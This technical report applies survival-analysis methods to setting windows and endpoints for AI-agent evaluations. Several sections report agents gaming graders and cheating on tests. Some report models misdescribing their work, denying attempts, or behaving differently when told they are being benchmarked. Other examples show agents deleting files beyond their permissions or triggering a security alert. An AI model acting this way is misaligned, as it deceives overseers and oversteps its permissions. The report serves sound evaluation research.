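# Choosing observation windows and endpoints for evaluations of long-running AI agents

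## What an agent run records: clocks, endpoints and cut-off runs

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by running a command, reading the result and choosing the next command until it finishes or something stops it. Older tests of language models needed only one question and one answer, but an agent can work for hours, so evaluators must decide how long to watch, which event counts as the outcome, and how to treat attempts that stop before that event happens. Medical researchers faced these decisions long ago because clinical trials usually end before every patient has relapsed or died. Their methods, called survival analysis, can be used for agents with some changes.

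*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide published by the AI company Anthropic in January 2026, defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and a grader as the logic that scores some part of the agent's performance. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools and manages its loop of actions. An evaluation always tests the model and harness together, so the score reflects both. Anthropic calls one attempt at a task a "trial", but "run" is clearer in a text that also discusses clinical trials. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the first step to whatever ends it.

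A run leaves behind a transcript of every output, tool call and intermediate result, as well as a changed environment. The grader should normally check the environment, because an agent may announce that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. With a full transcript, the evaluator can usually establish when something happened as well as whether it did. Most benchmarks make little use of this timing. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, point out that benchmarks typically report success rates at the end of the run, which give little insight into how problems develop during it.

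### The clocks

An evaluator can use steps, tokens, wall-clock time or money as the clock for a run. A step is one call to the model and the tool actions that follow from it. Tokens are the fragments of text the model reads and writes. Money is the cost of those tokens and, in a thorough accounting, of any machines the agent used. The window is how long the evaluator observes a run, measured on any of these clocks.

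When a limit ends a run depends on exactly what the limit counts. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has separate limits for messages and turns. A turn is a single call to the model and often produces several messages, so a limit of 30 messages usually ends a run well before a limit of 30 turns would. According to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, an evaluator can also choose to count all tokens or only those that the model writes. The gap between the two counts widens during a run because the model takes in the growing conversation again at each call. Inspect also measures time in two ways: total elapsed time, and a "working time" that leaves out waiting for a busy model service or for a person to approve an action. If the limit is on total elapsed time, slow service from the model's provider can end a run that was going well. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure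 noise in agentic coding evals* anecdotally reports a similar effect, with pass rates that fluctuated by time of day.

Different clocks, such as elapsed time and tokens used, can give very different measures of a run's length. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of end-to-end technical tasks, has a flat limit of eight hours per task, which the leading models rarely or never reach. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 used 21.6 billion and 6.5 billion tokens, respectively, in their leaderboard runs. A common token limit in place of the time limit would have restricted Sonnet 5 much more than Opus 5.

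None of these clocks measures how long a person would need for the task. The evaluation group METR uses that quantity to define an agent's time horizon, which is the human completion time of tasks the agent is predicted to complete with a given probability, usually 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, but it is easy to misread as how long an agent can work alone. METR also reports that agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a "two-hour task" may fit in a half-hour window.

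### Two kinds of endpoint

The endpoint is the event or measurement that an evaluation counts as the outcome of a run. Its most important property for timing is whether anyone wants it to happen.

Time to success is measured up to a wanted event. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (November 2026) gives a typical definition, counting the interactions an agent needs to complete its task. Time to failure is measured up to an unwanted event. Bogdanov and colleagues built a pure case of it from the marshmallow test, a psychology experiment in which a child can eat one treat now or wait for a larger reward. At each of 20 steps, the agent either waited or claimed a small payoff, which ended the run and counted as the failure. They collected 84,540 runs and recorded the step of the first claim in each.

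Shortening the window gives the agent less time to succeed and less time to fail, so its success rate and failure rate each fall or stay the same. The agent therefore looks worse on a time-to-success endpoint and better on a time-to-failure endpoint. An evaluator who shortens the window to save money will tend to understate the agent's capability and overstate its safety from the same runs.

Both numbers are correct as long as each is reported with its window. "Solved 30% of tasks within 50 steps" can be accurate, but it becomes misleading if the reader drops "within 50 steps".

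### Censoring, survival and hazard

If the window closes before the event has happened, the evaluator knows only that the event lies beyond the end of the window, if it happens at all. Statisticians call this partial knowledge censoring. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003), a tutorial for cancer researchers, lists three ways it arises: the study closes before the patient has had the event, the patient drops out of contact, or a different event makes further observation impossible. The corresponding cases in agent runs are that the window ends, a server fault kills the run, or the agent submits a wrong answer and stops. A wrong answer is a competing event, meaning one that ends the run and prevents success, and it needs separate methods.

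This report calls a run "cut off" if the end of the window stopped it before its outcome occurred. Many engineers call such a run "truncated", but in statistics that word refers to cases that never enter the data, as when a team's archive keeps only the runs that finished and nobody can tell how many others there were. A cut-off run is in the data, and its length is known.

Two functions describe when events happen. The survival function S(t) is the probability that the event has not happened by time t. It starts at 1 and never rises. When the event is success, a run "survives" while its task is unsolved, and the share solved by time t is 1 − S(t). The hazard h(t) is the rate at which the event happens at time t among runs where it has not yet happened. If time is counted in whole steps, the hazard is the probability that the event happens at step t, given that it has not happened earlier.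 On a continuous clock, h(t) = −d log S(t)/dt, so each function determines the other. S(t) summarizes what has happened by time t, while the hazard shows whether another hundred steps are likely to be worth running.

If every run lasted until its event, estimating S(t) would be simple counting. With censoring, the standard method is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. Take the times t₁, t₂, … at which events occur. Let nⱼ be the number of runs under observation and still without the event just before tⱼ, and dⱼ the number of events at tⱼ. Then

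S(tⱼ) = S(tⱼ₋₁) × (1 − dⱼ/nⱼ), with S(0) = 1.

The fraction dⱼ/nⱼ estimates the hazard at tⱼ, so each factor is the estimated chance that a run gets past tⱼ without the event. A run that stops early counts in n until observation ends, and its removal does not lower the curve.

### Ten runs, worked through

Suppose an agent attempts a task ten times, each with a window of 100 steps. Four runs succeed, at steps 20, 40, 40 and 70. Server faults stop two runs, at steps 30 and 60. The other four are still going at step 100.

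| Step | What happens | Runs observed just before | Factor | S(t) | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | one success | 10 | 1 − 1/10 = 0.90 | 0.900 | 10% |
| 30 | server fault | 9 | none | 0.900 | 10% |
| 40 | two successes | 8 | 1 − 2/8 = 0.75 | 0.675 | 32.5% |
| 60 | server fault | 6 | none | 0.675 | 32.5% |
| 70 | one success | 5 | 1 − 1/5 = 0.80 | 0.540 | 46% |
| 100 | window ends | 4 | none | 0.540 | 46% |

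The Kaplan–Meier estimate is 46% solved by step 100. Counting the two faults as failures gives 4 out of 10, or 40%, while dropping them gives 4 out of 8, or 50%.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate of 46% in effect counts each interrupted run as a fraction of a success, equal to its estimated chance of success by step 100. That chance is 1 − 0.540/0.900 = 0.4 for a run unsolved after step 30, and 1 − 0.540/0.675 = 0.2 for one unsolved after step 60. The total is therefore 4 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 4.6 successes out of 10. Counting faults as failures gives both interrupted runs a value of 0. Dropping them is equivalent to counting each as 0.5, as if it had just begun, which ignores the 30 and 60 steps already spent without a solution.

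With ten runs, the standard error of the estimate is about 17 percentage points, which is larger than any of the differences between 40, 46 and 50%. More runs would reduce the standard error but would not fix a wrong rule for handling the faults.

The same table shows how the length of the window affects the result. An evaluator who had stopped at step 50 would have reported 32.5%. If the four successes had instead been deletions of a user's files, stopping at step 50 would have made the agent look safer by the same 13.5 points. The table ends at step 100, so it can't show whether the four cut-off runs would have succeeded later.

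The robotics benchmark *PhAIL* (2026) applies Kaplan–Meier to the time a robot takes to place each object successfully. It keeps timeouts in the data as censored observations because "the policy was working when we stopped watching it", but gives hard failures a success time of infinity, so the curve of successes levels off below 100%. Inspect, by contrast, sends runs that hit a limit to the grader by default, and the grader nearly always marks them "incorrect". This is fair for measuring whether the agent solves the task within the limit, but it misleads readers who want to know whether the agent can solve the task at all.

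### When a stop carries information

Everything above assumes that censoring is unrelated to the outcome. According to Clark and colleagues, people who leave the study at a given point should be as likely to have a later event as those who remain. If a patient withdraws because the disease is getting worse, the assumption fails and the standard methods are invalid.

A step limit fixed in advance is the safest kind of cut-off for agent runs. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats such limits as "administrative" censoring, with budgets ranging from 7 steps on a question-answering benchmark to 50 on Tau2-Bench, which simulates customer service. It does not extend this treatment to runs that ended because the agent produced output the harness could not execute. Malformed output is evidence that the agent was struggling, so a method that assumes the run would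 otherwise have continued like the other runs will overstate the agent's performance.

Server faults often arise from the run itself, even though they seem to come from outside. Anthropic ran an earlier version of Terminal-Bench under six settings of memory and processor limits, with the same model, harness and tasks. Infrastructure errors hit 5.8% of attempts under the strictest setting and 0.5% with no cap. Tripling the strictest allowance cut errors to 2.1%, but the change in success rates was within the noise. Most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Some crashes also resulted from the agent's choices, such as installing a heavy set of software packages when a leaner solution would have fitted in memory.

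If the two faults in the ten-run example were of that kind, 40% is the better estimate and the Kaplan–Meier figure is too high. Without any assumption about the interrupted runs, the evaluator can establish only that the share solved by step 100 is between 40% (if neither run would have solved the task by then) and 60% (if both would have). When two runs in ten end in faults, the transcripts are worth reading to see what the agent was doing when the server went down.

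Setting the limit on one clock and analysing the runs on another can cause a similar problem. If the limit is in tokens and the analysis is in steps, an agent that is stuck may write long, repetitive reasoning and use up its tokens in fewer steps, so its run is cut off at an earlier step because it was failing. The simplest protection is to analyse the runs on the clock that set the limit.

### Patients and agents

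Clinical trials needed these tools because patients join a study over several years, but the study closes on one date. In one of the datasets that Clark and colleagues use, doctors diagnosed the patients between 1990 and 1999 and follow-up ended in December 2000, so some patients could have nearly eleven years of observation and others about one. Raw proportions also leave out when events happen. In a lung cancer trial from the same tutorial, 81% of patients relapsed after radiotherapy alone and 69% after radiotherapy with chemotherapy. The median time to relapse was 232 days in the first group and 402 days in the second.

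Agent evaluations can avoid much of this because evaluators can give every run the same window and repeat runs. Repeating runs is worthwhile because a score based on one run per task depends on which run the evaluator picks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on a software-repair benchmark and found that such scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. But repeating one task doesn't provide separate evidence about other tasks. METR runs each task six times, and its GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take humans 90 minutes to three hours and always failed on another third.

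An evaluator can also restart a crashed run, or raise the limit and let a cut-off run continue, which no trial can do with a patient. But these choices can violate the assumption about censoring. Restarting every crashed run gives a second attempt to an agent whose own memory use caused the crash, and extending only the runs that look promising makes the length of observation depend on how well the agent was doing.

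Evaluators usually choose short windows to save compute. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* sets a separate censoring time for each task to stay within a budget, because interactions take a lot of compute. Longer windows leave less of the budget for repeat runs and other tasks.

Finally, an agent may know its window and plan around it. METR (2026) notes that a score read partway through a long run matches the score from a short run only if the agent's behaviour depends only on the past, not on the budget it expects. If the agent in the example had known it had 50 steps, it might have skipped its tests and submitted at step 45. METR considers it unclear how big this effect is in practice, so an evaluator who needs the 50-step figure does best to run the agent with a 50-step limit.

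## Defining the endpoint: what counts as success or failure

Two evaluators can observe the same runs over the same window and still disagree about which agent did better, because they defined the outcome differently. Suppose agents A and B each try five times to move a company's records to a new database. Ten automatic checks test the result, and the agents must not delete files outside their own folder.

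| Run | Checks passed | Files deleted | Files missing at the end | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | $5 |
| A2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | $6 |
| A3 | 10 | 3 | 3 | $5 |
| A4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | $4 |
| A5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $4 |
| B1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | $2 |
| B2 | 10 | 1 | 0 | $3 |
| B3 | 9 | 0 | 0 | $3 |
| B4 | 9 | 0 | 0 | $2 |
| B5 | 8 | 1 | 0 | $3 |

In B2 and B5 the agent restored the file it had deleted. Six reasonable endpoints give these findings:

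| Endpoint | Agent A | Agent B | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that passed all ten checks | 60% | 40% | A |
| Average share of checks passed | 70% | 92% | B |
| Runs with any deletion | 20% | 40% | A |
| Runs with files missing at the end | 20% | 0% | B |
| Total files deleted | 3 | 2 | B |
| At least one full pass in five attempts | yes | yes | neither |

Five runs each are far too few to rank real agents. But a thousand runs in the same proportions would leave the same disagreements, so more data can't settle them.

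### All-or-nothing scores and partial credit

Agent A either finishes the job or gets lost early, while agent B nearly always comes close. If the company can't use a database that fails one check, it needs to know how often each agent passes all ten. If an engineer will finish the work anyway, partial credit is more useful, provided the ten checks stand for roughly equal amounts of work.

All-or-nothing scoring also changes how large an improvement appears. Suppose a task has L steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and a single error fails the task. The chance of success is then p^L. On a 20-step task, raising p from 95% to 98% raises the success rate from 36% to 67%, but the average share of correct steps rises by only three percentage points. Both changes reflect the same drop in the expected number of errors, from 1 to 0.4. Real agents often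 notice and repair their errors, so the formula illustrates the effect but does not forecast their scores.

The same scoring can completely hide a weak agent's ability. An agent that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the 20-step task about 1.2% of the time, so there is a 56% chance that 50 runs contain no success. The evaluator would then report a score of zero.

### The argument over sudden abilities

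This effect was central to a long dispute about language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. This worried safety researchers because a dangerous ability might appear without warning.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the apparent jumps in ability came from the metric. They assumed that a model's chance p of getting a single token right rises smoothly with its size. An exact-match score on an answer of L tokens is then about p^L, which stays near zero for small models and later climbs steeply. The number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p), which falls smoothly as models grow.

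"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested four models of the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. On answers of four or five digits, exact-match scores rose suddenly with model size. When the researchers graded the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or change to reach the right answer, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match.

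The researchers next examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics: exact match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives credit only if the model puts the highest probability on the right option. That figure would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that used those two metrics, because widely used metrics would account for more of the claimed abilities anyway. Regrading provides better evidence. When the researchers replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities, the jumps disappeared for Google's LaMDA models. They could also deliberately create jumps in image-recognition networks by giving credit only when a network classified several images correctly in a row.

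The main reply, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), objects that a model's Brier score can improve without the model understanding the questions any better, because the score also depends on how the model spreads probability over the wrong options. On four-option questions, a model that always gives each option 25% has a Brier error of 0.75. A model that always puts 100% on the first option averages 1.5 if the right answer is equally likely to be in any position. Moving from the second model to the first would look like progress, even though neither model's answers depend on the question.

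The same paper also plots ability against training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, instead of against size. It finds that some abilities appear only once the loss falls below a certain point, even when measured with continuous metrics. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reviews this result and a different explanation, which attributes the apparent new abilities to memory, linguistic knowledge and learning from examples in the prompt. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the warning about thresholds and looks at continuous measures inside the models instead, but still reports discontinuous changes. The textbook-style account in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) continues to describe the suddenness as contested.

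These findings are compatible, since Schaeffer and colleagues never claimed that language models can't have emergent abilities. A jump in an all-or-nothing score is weak evidence of a jump in the model's ability, so an evaluator who wants to forecast progress also needs a graded score. The all-or-nothing score may still be the one a user cares about. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best metric depends on human preferences, and they knew of no study that measured whether people's judgements have all-or-nothing thresholds.

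### Final state, first event or every event

The state of the environment at the end is usually the right evidence of success, but it can be poor evidence of safety. Agent B deleted files in two runs and then restored them, so a check for missing files at the end of each run would find no problem. Whether the deletions should count depends on what the evaluator wants to know. They don't add to the damage the owner is left with, but both count as times the agent overstepped its permissions. Other harms can't be undone, such as sending a password to a stranger.

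An "ever happened" endpoint requires a log of the whole run and a person or program to read it. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a language model that reads the full record of reasoning and actions and decides whether the agent cheated at any point. This monitor labels individual actions as well as whole runs, so AISI can count either cheating actions or runs that contain cheating.

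The choice between the two counts matters for A3, where the agent deleted three files. If one careless command removed all three, counting three events overstates the problem. If the agent deleted them on three separate occasions, recording only "at least one deletion" hides the repetition. The Kaplan–Meier curve uses only the first event in each run. To measure the average number of events per run, an evaluator has to let runs continue after the first violation, which may be unwise outside a sandbox. Repeated events within a run are rarely independent, so the sample size for error bars is the number of runs (or tasks), not the number of events.

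### Composite endpoints

Clinical trials often merge several outcomes into a composite endpoint, such as "death, heart attack or stroke", and count the first one that each patient has. This counts more patients as having an event, so a smaller trial can detect a difference. However, a common, less serious component can determine the result.

In the 2006 DREAM trial, people at risk of diabetes received rosiglitazone or a placebo, and the composite endpoint was diabetes or death. One or the other occurred in 11.6% of the drug group and 26.0% of the placebo group. Deaths were nearly equal, at 1.1% and 1.3%, so almost all the benefit came from fewer diagnoses of diabetes. Heart failure was not part of the composite, and 14 people on the drug developed it, compared with two on the placebo.

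The two database agents show the same problem. If a bad run is one with a deletion or a failed check, agent A has three bad runs in five and agent B has four. If the evaluator adds "or a cost above $3", all five of A's runs become bad while B stays at four, so the ranking reverses. Cost is the least serious component, but it decides the ranking because the composite counts a one-dollar overspend the same as three lost files.

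### The win ratio

Stuart Pocock and colleagues proposed the win ratio in 2012 to give priority to the more serious outcomes. The method pairs each patient in one group with each patient in the other and compares them on the most serious outcome, usually death, over the follow-up time they share. If they tie, it compares them on the next outcome, and so on down the list. The win ratio is the number of pairs the new treatment wins divided by the number it loses. Pairs still tied at the end of the list are left out.

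For the two agents, the list might be a serious violation (any deletion), then task failure (fewer than ten checks passed), then cost. Comparing each of one agent's five runs with each of the other's five gives 25 pairs.

| Deciding outcome | Pairs won by A | Pairs won by B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious violation | 8 | 3 |
| Task failure | 5 | 2 |
| Cost | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 13 | 12 |

Each of A's four clean runs beats both of B's runs with deletions, which gives A eight wins. A's one run with deletions loses to each of B's three clean runs. The other 14 pairs tie on violations. Task failure decides seven of them, five for A and two for B, and B wins the remaining seven because its runs are cheaper. The win ratio for A is 13/12, or 1.08, which is close to even.

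Without cost, those seven pairs become ties and the ratio is 13/5, or 2.6. Cost can still matter when it is ranked last, because it almost always differs between two runs and so settles nearly every pair that reaches it. Setting a margin reduces this effect. If cost decides a pair only when the difference is more than $2, B wins two pairs on cost instead of seven, and the ratio is 13/7, or about 1.9. Because the margin can change the result this much, the evaluator has to choose it before seeing the data.

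For a benchmark with many tasks, it makes sense to pair only runs of the same task, because otherwise a run can win just because its task was easier. Pairs that share a run are not independent, so a confidence interval has to reflect that the 25 pairs above come from only ten runs. Pairwise wins can also be circular, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A, so the win ratio is better suited to comparing two agents than to ranking twenty on a leaderboard.

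### One attempt, any of k, or all of k

If an agent succeeds in 70% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%. The chance that all five succeed is 0.7⁵, or 17%. Engineers often write these measures as pass@k and pass^k.

"Any of five" suits work where a good attempt can be identified easily and reliably, as with a proof checker in mathematics, while "all of five" suits a service that has to work every time. For unwanted events, "any of k" is often the figure that matters to the agent's deployer, because a violation that occurs in one run in a thousand has a 63% chance of occurring at least once in a thousand runs.

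These formulas apply to one task at a time, and using them on an average across tasks can give very wrong results. In one range of task lengths, METR's GPT-5 agent always solved about a third of the tasks and never solved another third. Suppose it solved each of the rest half the time, so that its average was 50%. Applied to that average, the formulas would give 97% for "any of five" and 3% for "all five". Calculating the figures for each task and then averaging them gives the correct results, 66% and 34%.

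Calculating "all of k" or "any of k" directly from the observed success rate also gives a biased estimate when each task has only a few runs. If c of a task's n runs succeed, the unbiased estimate for "all of k" is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. For four successes in six runs and k = 2, this is 6/15, or 40%, whereas squaring 4/6 gives 44%. The estimate for "any of k" is one minus the same fraction computed with the failures, which is 1 − 1/15, or 93%, in this example.

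### Automatic and human judgement

An automatic grader is cheap and applies the same rule to every run, but it checks only what its designers thought to test. According to METR, agents score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when it is graded automatically. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports a test of six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two models at the top of its own index of benchmark scores.

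Human reviewers make mistakes too. In a tentative forum post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had described its solutions so plausibly that the grader seemed to be wrong, but a closer look showed that the descriptions didn't match the code. Reviewers therefore need to examine the work itself, preferably without knowing which model did it, much as trial committees judge medical events without knowing which treatment the patient received.

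Which runs the reviewers see also matters. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag runs that may have exploited the grader, and several people then review the flagged runs. If reviewers look only at suspicious passes, they can lower an agent's score but never raise it. Reading a random sample of failures as well would catch a grader that rejects correct work, which does happen. When METR (2026) revised its task suite in January, it removed 15 tasks and updated 53, generally because of confusing descriptions, scoring errors, or how easily the tasks could be exploited.

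### Runs that pass by exploiting the grader

When an agent passes by breaking the rules, the grader records a success, but the run is a failure for anyone who wanted the task done. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness.

METR's standard rule counts such runs as failures, which gave Sol a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted them as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of the three estimates robust, and its task suite can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The choice of rule would also change Sol's rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes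 that 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos.

Counting cheating runs as failures measures how often the agent solves the task by permitted means, which may understate how often it could do so if it had to. Counting them as successes measures how often the agent passes the grader's checks. Discarding them assumes that the agent would otherwise have done as well as in its remaining runs, but it may have cheated because it was stuck. Discarding also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR's standard rule is the most defensible for a headline figure, as long as the evaluator also publishes the number of cheating runs and the result with them counted the other way. A better remedy is to repair the task and run it again.

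Attempted cheating should be a separate endpoint, because a failed attempt doesn't change the score but still shows how the agent behaves. AISI found that every model it checked attempted to cheat in some of its cybersecurity evaluations, with no clear trend as capability increased. Its rates are lower bounds because the monitor misses some cases. Asking the models could not replace monitoring, since they did not consistently admit to the attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time. In one evaluation, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model's attempts set off a security alert at the institute, but a success rate would have counted the run as an ordinary failure.

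Cheating rates depend heavily on the definition and the test. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash on a public tracker that the safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Gray Swan's definition includes crossing a boundary the agent should have respected, such as deleting another team's file to free up disk space, while METR's covers only behaviour that improves the agent's result in the evaluation. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1% on the tracker. On the benchmark that peralice used, they cheated in roughly 10% and 30% of runs, respectively.

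The prompt also affects the measured rate. In one of peralice's test environments, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7% after a single line was added stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate also depends on whether runs or scenarios are counted. Gray Swan repeats each variant of its 25 scenarios five times. One scenario in 25 is 4%, so a rate of 0.8% must be an average over runs. A model that cheats in 4.1% of runs, independently each time, has about a 19% chance of cheating at least once in five runs.

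## How short windows create apparent failures

Even with a well-chosen endpoint, a time-to-success score depends on when the evaluator stops watching. Suppose two harnesses run the same model, and each can eventually solve 80% of a benchmark's tasks. On those tasks, solving times follow an exponential distribution, with a mean of 20 minutes for the fast harness and 40 minutes for the slow one. "Exponential" means that the hazard is constant, so an unsolved run has the same chance of success in the next minute however long it has been going. If m is the mean solving time, the share of tasks solved by time t is

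0.8 × (1 − e^(−t/m)).

| Window | Fast harness | Slow harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 42% | 25% | 17 |
| 30 minutes | 62% | 42% | 20 |
| 1 hour | 76% | 62% | 14 |
| 2 hours | 80% | 76% | 4 |
| 4 hours | 80% | 80% | 0 |

Each score is one point on a rising curve. The slow harness follows the same curve as the fast one at half the speed, so it takes an hour to reach the score that the fast one reaches in 30 minutes. The gap between their scores is widest at about 28 minutes. An evaluator who chose a 30-minute window would report nearly the largest possible difference between them, and readers would probably mistake it for a difference in ability.

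At 30 minutes, the slow harness has failed on 58% of tasks. This total combines the 38% of tasks it would have solved with more time and the 20% it can never solve. Counting timeouts does not separate the two groups, because a run on a task the agent can't solve may also continue until the window ends. The evaluator has to extend the window to tell them apart.

### Terminal-Bench with up to 32 times the time

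In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, released the result as version 2.1, and tested 19 combinations of model and harness on both versions. Some of the original resource limits had been too tight for the benchmark's own reference solutions or tests. When they changed only the time and memory limits for one password-cracking task, the average pass rate rose from 75% to 87%.

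At the default time limits of version 2.1, timeouts accounted for more than half of all failed runs. The share ranged from 68% with Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, to 18% with Google's Gemini CLI. These harnesses ran different models, so the difference does not come from the harness alone. The analysis excludes runs that ended in infrastructure errors, about 27% of the total. The benchmark tests whatever state the agent has left behind, so a run that times out can still pass, and 11.8% of the timed-out runs that reached the grader did.

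The researchers then raised the time limits for some of the agents by up to 32 times, which turns 15 minutes into eight hours. At the default limits, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher with Codex, OpenAI's own harness, than with Terminus-2, the benchmark's standard harness. The longer limits closed that gap, and they cut the gap for the smaller GPT 5.4 mini from 30 points to 5. Most of Codex's apparent advantage was therefore speed, as in the example with two harnesses.

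Three smaller open models (Qwen 3.5 9B, Qwen 3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B) solved many more tasks as the time limits rose, but their scores levelled off below those of the stronger models. At the longest limits, few runs timed out except those of the Qwen models, so most of the remaining failures were runs in which the agent had finished and was wrong. Such failures are much better evidence of limited ability than a low score at the default setting. This evidence covers only the harnesses and settings that Buchanan and colleagues tried, and the Qwen models might have improved a little more with even longer runs.

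### Token budgets on seven benchmarks

AISI has measured the same effect in tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested three generations each of Anthropic and OpenAI models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five benchmarks. Each model had ten runs per task, five of them with feedback on whether its answers were correct. When a conversation grew too long for the model's context window, the harness replaced the earlier part with a summary the model had written.

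They recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first produced its best answer, so they could read off the score at any smaller budget without running a separate experiment for each. This works only if agents don't plan around the limit they expect. The table compares their largest budgets with the upper end of what other evaluators typically use.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
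|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (technical tasks) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

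The last column is a rough conversion that assumes scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of the budget. The conversion matters for Terminal-Bench because its small gain of 1.3 points came from a budget increase of only 37%. All six models were still improving on it at 10 million tokens. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro, by contrast, had almost levelled off. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from twelve tasks and the gains varied widely between models.

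The measured gain depends on where the window starts as well as where it ends. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 post about the same research, reports that performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. This is compatible with the small gains in the table, which are measured from budgets of 7.3 million and 16 million tokens. METR argues that if the returns to extra spending don't level off, a score at one spending level is not a satisfactory metric, and that the rate of return can be more useful.

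McFadyen and colleagues also used earlier AISI data on two cybersecurity tests. The first was a set of 71 "capture the flag" tasks, in which an agent proves it has broken into a system by retrieving a hidden string. All ten models tested on these tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. The second test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Three of the five models tested on it were still improving at 100 million tokens.

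A low fixed token budget tends to understate the abilities of the newest models the most. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 post written with the security company Irregular, many older models plateaued quickly because they lost track of their progress or could not recover from mistakes, while models released from about November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were first solved when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

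HealthBench is the clear exception, because all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that the models had no tools on HealthBench, and compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. But the lack of tools can't be the whole explanation, because the models had none on Humanity's Last Exam either, and scores there kept rising well beyond the usual budget. McFadyen and colleagues also mention other possibilities, such as an automatic judge that can't distinguish between good answers.

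Smooth curves for whole benchmarks can hide abrupt changes on individual tasks. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, ICML 2026) found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a given task varies fairly little on a logarithmic scale. Each task therefore has a narrow range of token budgets in which success goes from unlikely to likely. Because these ranges differ between tasks, the average success rate rises gradually. An agent's benchmark score can be rising steadily at 10 million tokens even though the agent has almost no chance of solving a particular task with fewer than 30 million.

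The researchers also looked for a way to compare models with less compute. Fits to 20 runs that stopped at 1 million tokens could distinguish successive model generations, whereas the full evaluation used five runs on each of 107 tasks with budgets of 50 million tokens. But the fits could not reliably predict which new tasks a new model would solve, so evaluators who want to know that still need long runs.

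### Why the longest tasks fail first

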